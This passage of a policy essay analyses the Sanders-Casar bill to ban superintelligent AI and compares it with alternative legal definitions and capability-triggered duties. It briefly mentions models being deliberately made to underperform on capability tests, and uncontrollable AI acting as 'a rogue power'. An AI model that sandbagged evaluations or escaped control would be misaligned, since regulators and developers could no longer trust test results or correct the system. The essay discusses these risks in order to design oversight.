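Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar describe this as similar to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary also lists a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk.

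The nuclear comparison is useful, but it doesn't help the bill, because laboratories can measure how enriched uranium is, while no instrument measures whether an AI system exceeds people in most domains. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, less than 5 percent of the uranium in most power station fuel, and typically about 90 percent of the uranium in weapons. Two laboratories measuring the same sample will get nearly the same percentage.

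Two Supreme Court cases suggest how judges might approach the definition. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the court explained that a criminal law is vague if nobody can tell which fact the prosecutor has to prove, not just because that fact is hard to prove. The main ban leaves that fact unclear unless Congress specifies the domains, the people and the method of comparison. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was.

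The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is at least as speculative, because a jury would have to forecast the development of a technology about which specialists disagree by decades. The six listed traits would help if a court treated the list as complete, because some of them, such as assisting with the design of biological weapons, have a fairly clear meaning. They might not help much if the court treated them as examples of a wider category. The law in *Johnson* also listed examples, including burglary and arson, and the court in that case found that they made the category no clearer.

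A definition this loose gives a lot of power to whoever enforces it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, called the version announced on September 3 naive about the complexities of benchmarking and wrote that it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". An administration that disliked a company could choose tests on which that company's model did well, then charge the company's engineers. Preventing such selective enforcement is one of the main purposes of the vagueness doctrine.

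The recklessness standard could also discourage testing. Developers publish reports on what their models can do, and a report that found a 20 percent chance of one of the six traits would be strong evidence that the company knew about the risk. A company that ran fewer tests would leave less evidence. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is harder to prove than knowledge documented in the company's own report.

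### ITIF's objections and the sponsors' replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, objected on the day of the announcement. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, it said the ban would "sacrifice American innovation and competitiveness". In November, Daniel Castro made a broader argument in *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), published by the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate. He thinks Congress has to choose between an alliance of progressives and populist Republicans who want to restrain AI and a coalition of pragmatists in both parties who want to speed up its adoption.

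Castro's two paths are more compatible than he suggests. Congress could help hospitals adopt the models they can already buy and also forbid a handful of companies from building much more powerful ones. Casar makes roughly this argument when he separates medical uses from superintelligence. His argument would be more convincing if the precursor ban covered fewer existing models.

The sponsors would address concerns about competitiveness through diplomacy. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders compares this to arms control in the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan "had to sit down with Gorbachev". But Reagan kept deploying missiles in Europe while he negotiated, and both countries gave theirs up together under the 1987 treaty. His example supports a mutual limit, but not an American pause that begins before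 China has agreed to anything, which is what worries ITIF. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". He had already called for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

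A British supporter of a similar ban has a better reply. Quoted by Pinsent Masons, the supporter argued that uncontrollable AI built inside the UK would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". On this view, a country gains nothing by building superintelligence first, because it would not control the system. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described the American and British bills as parts of one movement, and ControlAI, a campaign group, says it is working with legislators in other countries too.

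The main dispute is whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. If it could, an American ban would risk giving China a decisive advantage, but if nobody could, there would be no advantage in building it first. Some people who work at AI companies lean towards the second view. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, expects superintelligence to go either extremely well or extremely badly, and supports the bill because "we shouldn't be playing such games".

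Casar also rejected relying on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". In their first press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the sponsors reminded the companies of their past pledges to stop if their models became too dangerous. This is a good argument for making such pledges binding, but a weaker one for the bill's general definition of superintelligence, because the pledges concerned particular abilities.

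R Street Institute also objects on economic grounds, citing a projection that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. With that much investment projected, a pause would be expensive. The institute also sees a contradiction between Sanders' wish to stop AI development and his separate plan for a public fund that would own shares in AI companies. There is little contradiction between the two, since governments have long taxed tobacco while trying to reduce smoking.

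### Other places to draw the line

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier bill, shows how a narrower definition might work. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025 with one cosponsor from each party, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, it defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people, but it also requires autonomy and the ability to modify itself. Each extra condition excludes some harmless systems but gives developers another way to avoid the definition. For example, it would not cover a very dangerous system that could not modify itself. This gap matters less than it would under the Sanders-Casar bill, because Hawley's bill would set up an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and would not ban superintelligence outright.

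Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. State bills in California also single out AI that improves itself. Recursive self-improvement is more specific than superintelligence, but drafters would still need to decide what counts. According to Reason, the term appears only once in the Sanders-Casar bill, which never defines it.

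If the skinny bill prohibited any company from letting AI more than double the speed of its research, no jury could be sure whether Anthropic had complied, because METR's estimate of the company's speedup was close to that limit and very uncertain. A rule about procedure would be easier to enforce. For example, the law could require a named employee to review and approve any large training run designed by an AI system before it began. Computer logs would show whether she had done so, though she might, like some other reviewers, sign without checking the design.

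Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute. Under Aguirre's proposal, companies could keep developing "narrowly-scoped AI tools" and systems well behind the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Before building systems that combined more intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to show an independent authority that they could control them.

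This is one of the few proposals that give narrow AI a real legal function, by exempting it from licensing. The label still has the faults it had elsewhere, since a tool for designing toxins is dangerous but would count as narrow. "Sufficient" control is no more precise than "superintelligence", but the vagueness does less harm here because a company would learn the authority's decision before it acted. Under a criminal ban, it might not find out until the verdict. Marcus also likes the incentive, because a company that solved the control problem could proceed without a new act of Congress.

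The companies have also made proposals. OpenAI has called for agreed limits on superintelligence, and its leaders suggested in 2023 that developers might agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improved each year. An agreement among competitors could start sooner than a statute, but any of them could leave it, and antitrust law might prevent it. Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. That approach needs no definition of general AI or superintelligence, but someone would have to decide which capabilities to limit.

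| Proposal | Where it draws the line | What happens beyond the line |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, main ban | AI that exceeds people in most domains or could disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
| Sanders and Casar, precursor ban | Any one of six traits | Ban |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | 10²⁵ operations of training compute | Halt, then a federal charter |
| Hawley's bill | AI that matches people, acts autonomously and can modify itself | Federal evaluation of advanced AI |
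| Casar's "skinny bill" | Recursive self-improvement | Ban until there is better control |
| Aguirre | AI beyond narrow tools and systems well behind the frontier | Allowed if the developer proves control |
| Microsoft | The most dangerous capabilities | Legal limits |

### Whether to legislate before general AI exists

The law professor Ryan Calo argued in 2018 that the questions raised by genuine AI were at least a century away, so the law should concentrate on systems that already existed. His timeline now looks too long. Even the cautious superforecasters on the LEAP panel now give a median year of 2047 for general AI, and Shane Legg thinks a modest version is more likely than not before 2028.

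The second half of the argument is that legislators have limited time, and people are already losing loans and jobs because of software that nobody checked. Marcus makes the same complaint about the Sanders-Casar bill, which he thinks focuses on hypothetical future risks at the expense of current ones. This argument about priorities would hold even if general AI were ten years away, provided that the present harms were serious enough and that working on one problem took effort away from the other.

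One objection to Calo is that legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main rules on high-risk uses will take effect in December 2027, six years and eight months later. A legislature that needed as long and wanted rules in force by the start of 2028 should have begun in the spring of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If general AI arrives in 2047, the same legislature can wait until 2040. Nobody can know now which date is right, but starting too early wastes some effort and may produce a bad law, while starting too late leaves a government with no rules, no inspectors and no legal right to see the system it is worried about.

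However, early laws sometimes miss important developments. The Commission's first draft had no category for general-purpose models, which became the most important part of the subject within two years. If Congress had written detailed rules for general AI in 2018, it would probably have written them for a robot or a single program acting alone, and they might not have covered a thousand agents cooperating on a message board.

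A law's definitions and numerical thresholds become outdated quickly, but an agency with trained staff, the power to inspect unreleased models and protection for employees who report dangers would be useful under almost any forecast. Legislators can therefore set up the agency first and leave the hardest definitions until later, as long as they don't imprison people for violating definitions that are still unsettled.

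### A duty triggered by a measurement

A third option is a statute that imposes a duty when a model reaches a measured level of a particular ability, whenever that happens. If the cautious forecasters are right, the duty would not apply for 20 years, and the statute would require little more than regular testing until then. If Legg is right, the duty would apply almost immediately.

The drafters would have to set the trigger below the level that worried them, because abilities keep improving between tests. Suppose they decided that a model needed strict security once it could do software tasks that take a skilled person a month, about 167 hours. The regulator tests each company's best model every six months, and the company has 90 days to comply after a positive result. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger on the day of the test, and nine months pass before the new security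 is in place. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 5.7 in nine months:

2^(9 ÷ 3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

The trigger therefore has to be about 30 hours (167 ÷ 5.7). The best public models already reach up to 27 hours. If horizons doubled only every seven months, a trigger of about 70 hours would be low enough. The trigger should also be lowered to allow for measurement error. The reanalysis of METR's data found possible errors of a factor of 2.3. Allowing for errors of that size would lower the 30-hour trigger to about 13 hours, which today's best models have passed.

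A capability trigger still requires a forecast, but an easier one. Legislators have to predict how fast one measured ability will improve over the next nine months, rather than when a disputed concept will become real, and they can correct the figure every year. Testing every month instead of every six months would also reduce the margin, since at the same rate the ability would grow by a factor of about 2.2 over a four-month delay.

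A time horizon is only an indirect measure of danger, and a poor one for biology. A trigger for help with biological weapons would need its own test, probably one that compared how well novices planned difficult laboratory work with and without the model. Each ability on the list would need a similar test, with experts to run it and some protection against companies deliberately making their models underperform. Abilities that nobody thought to list would not trigger any restrictions. A test on the day of release would come too late for a model its developer had already been using internally for months, so the regulator would also have to test during training.

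The precursor ban is close to this kind of law. It names particular abilities and does not depend on a date, but it includes no measurements to show when a model has those abilities. Congress could replace "could lead to" with published tests, and replace the immediate ban with a duty to stop, report the result and wait for the department's decision. It could then reserve prison for people who concealed a result or continued after an order to stop. A prosecutor could prove either offense from emails and computer logs, and a jury would not have to decide whether the model was smarter than a person.
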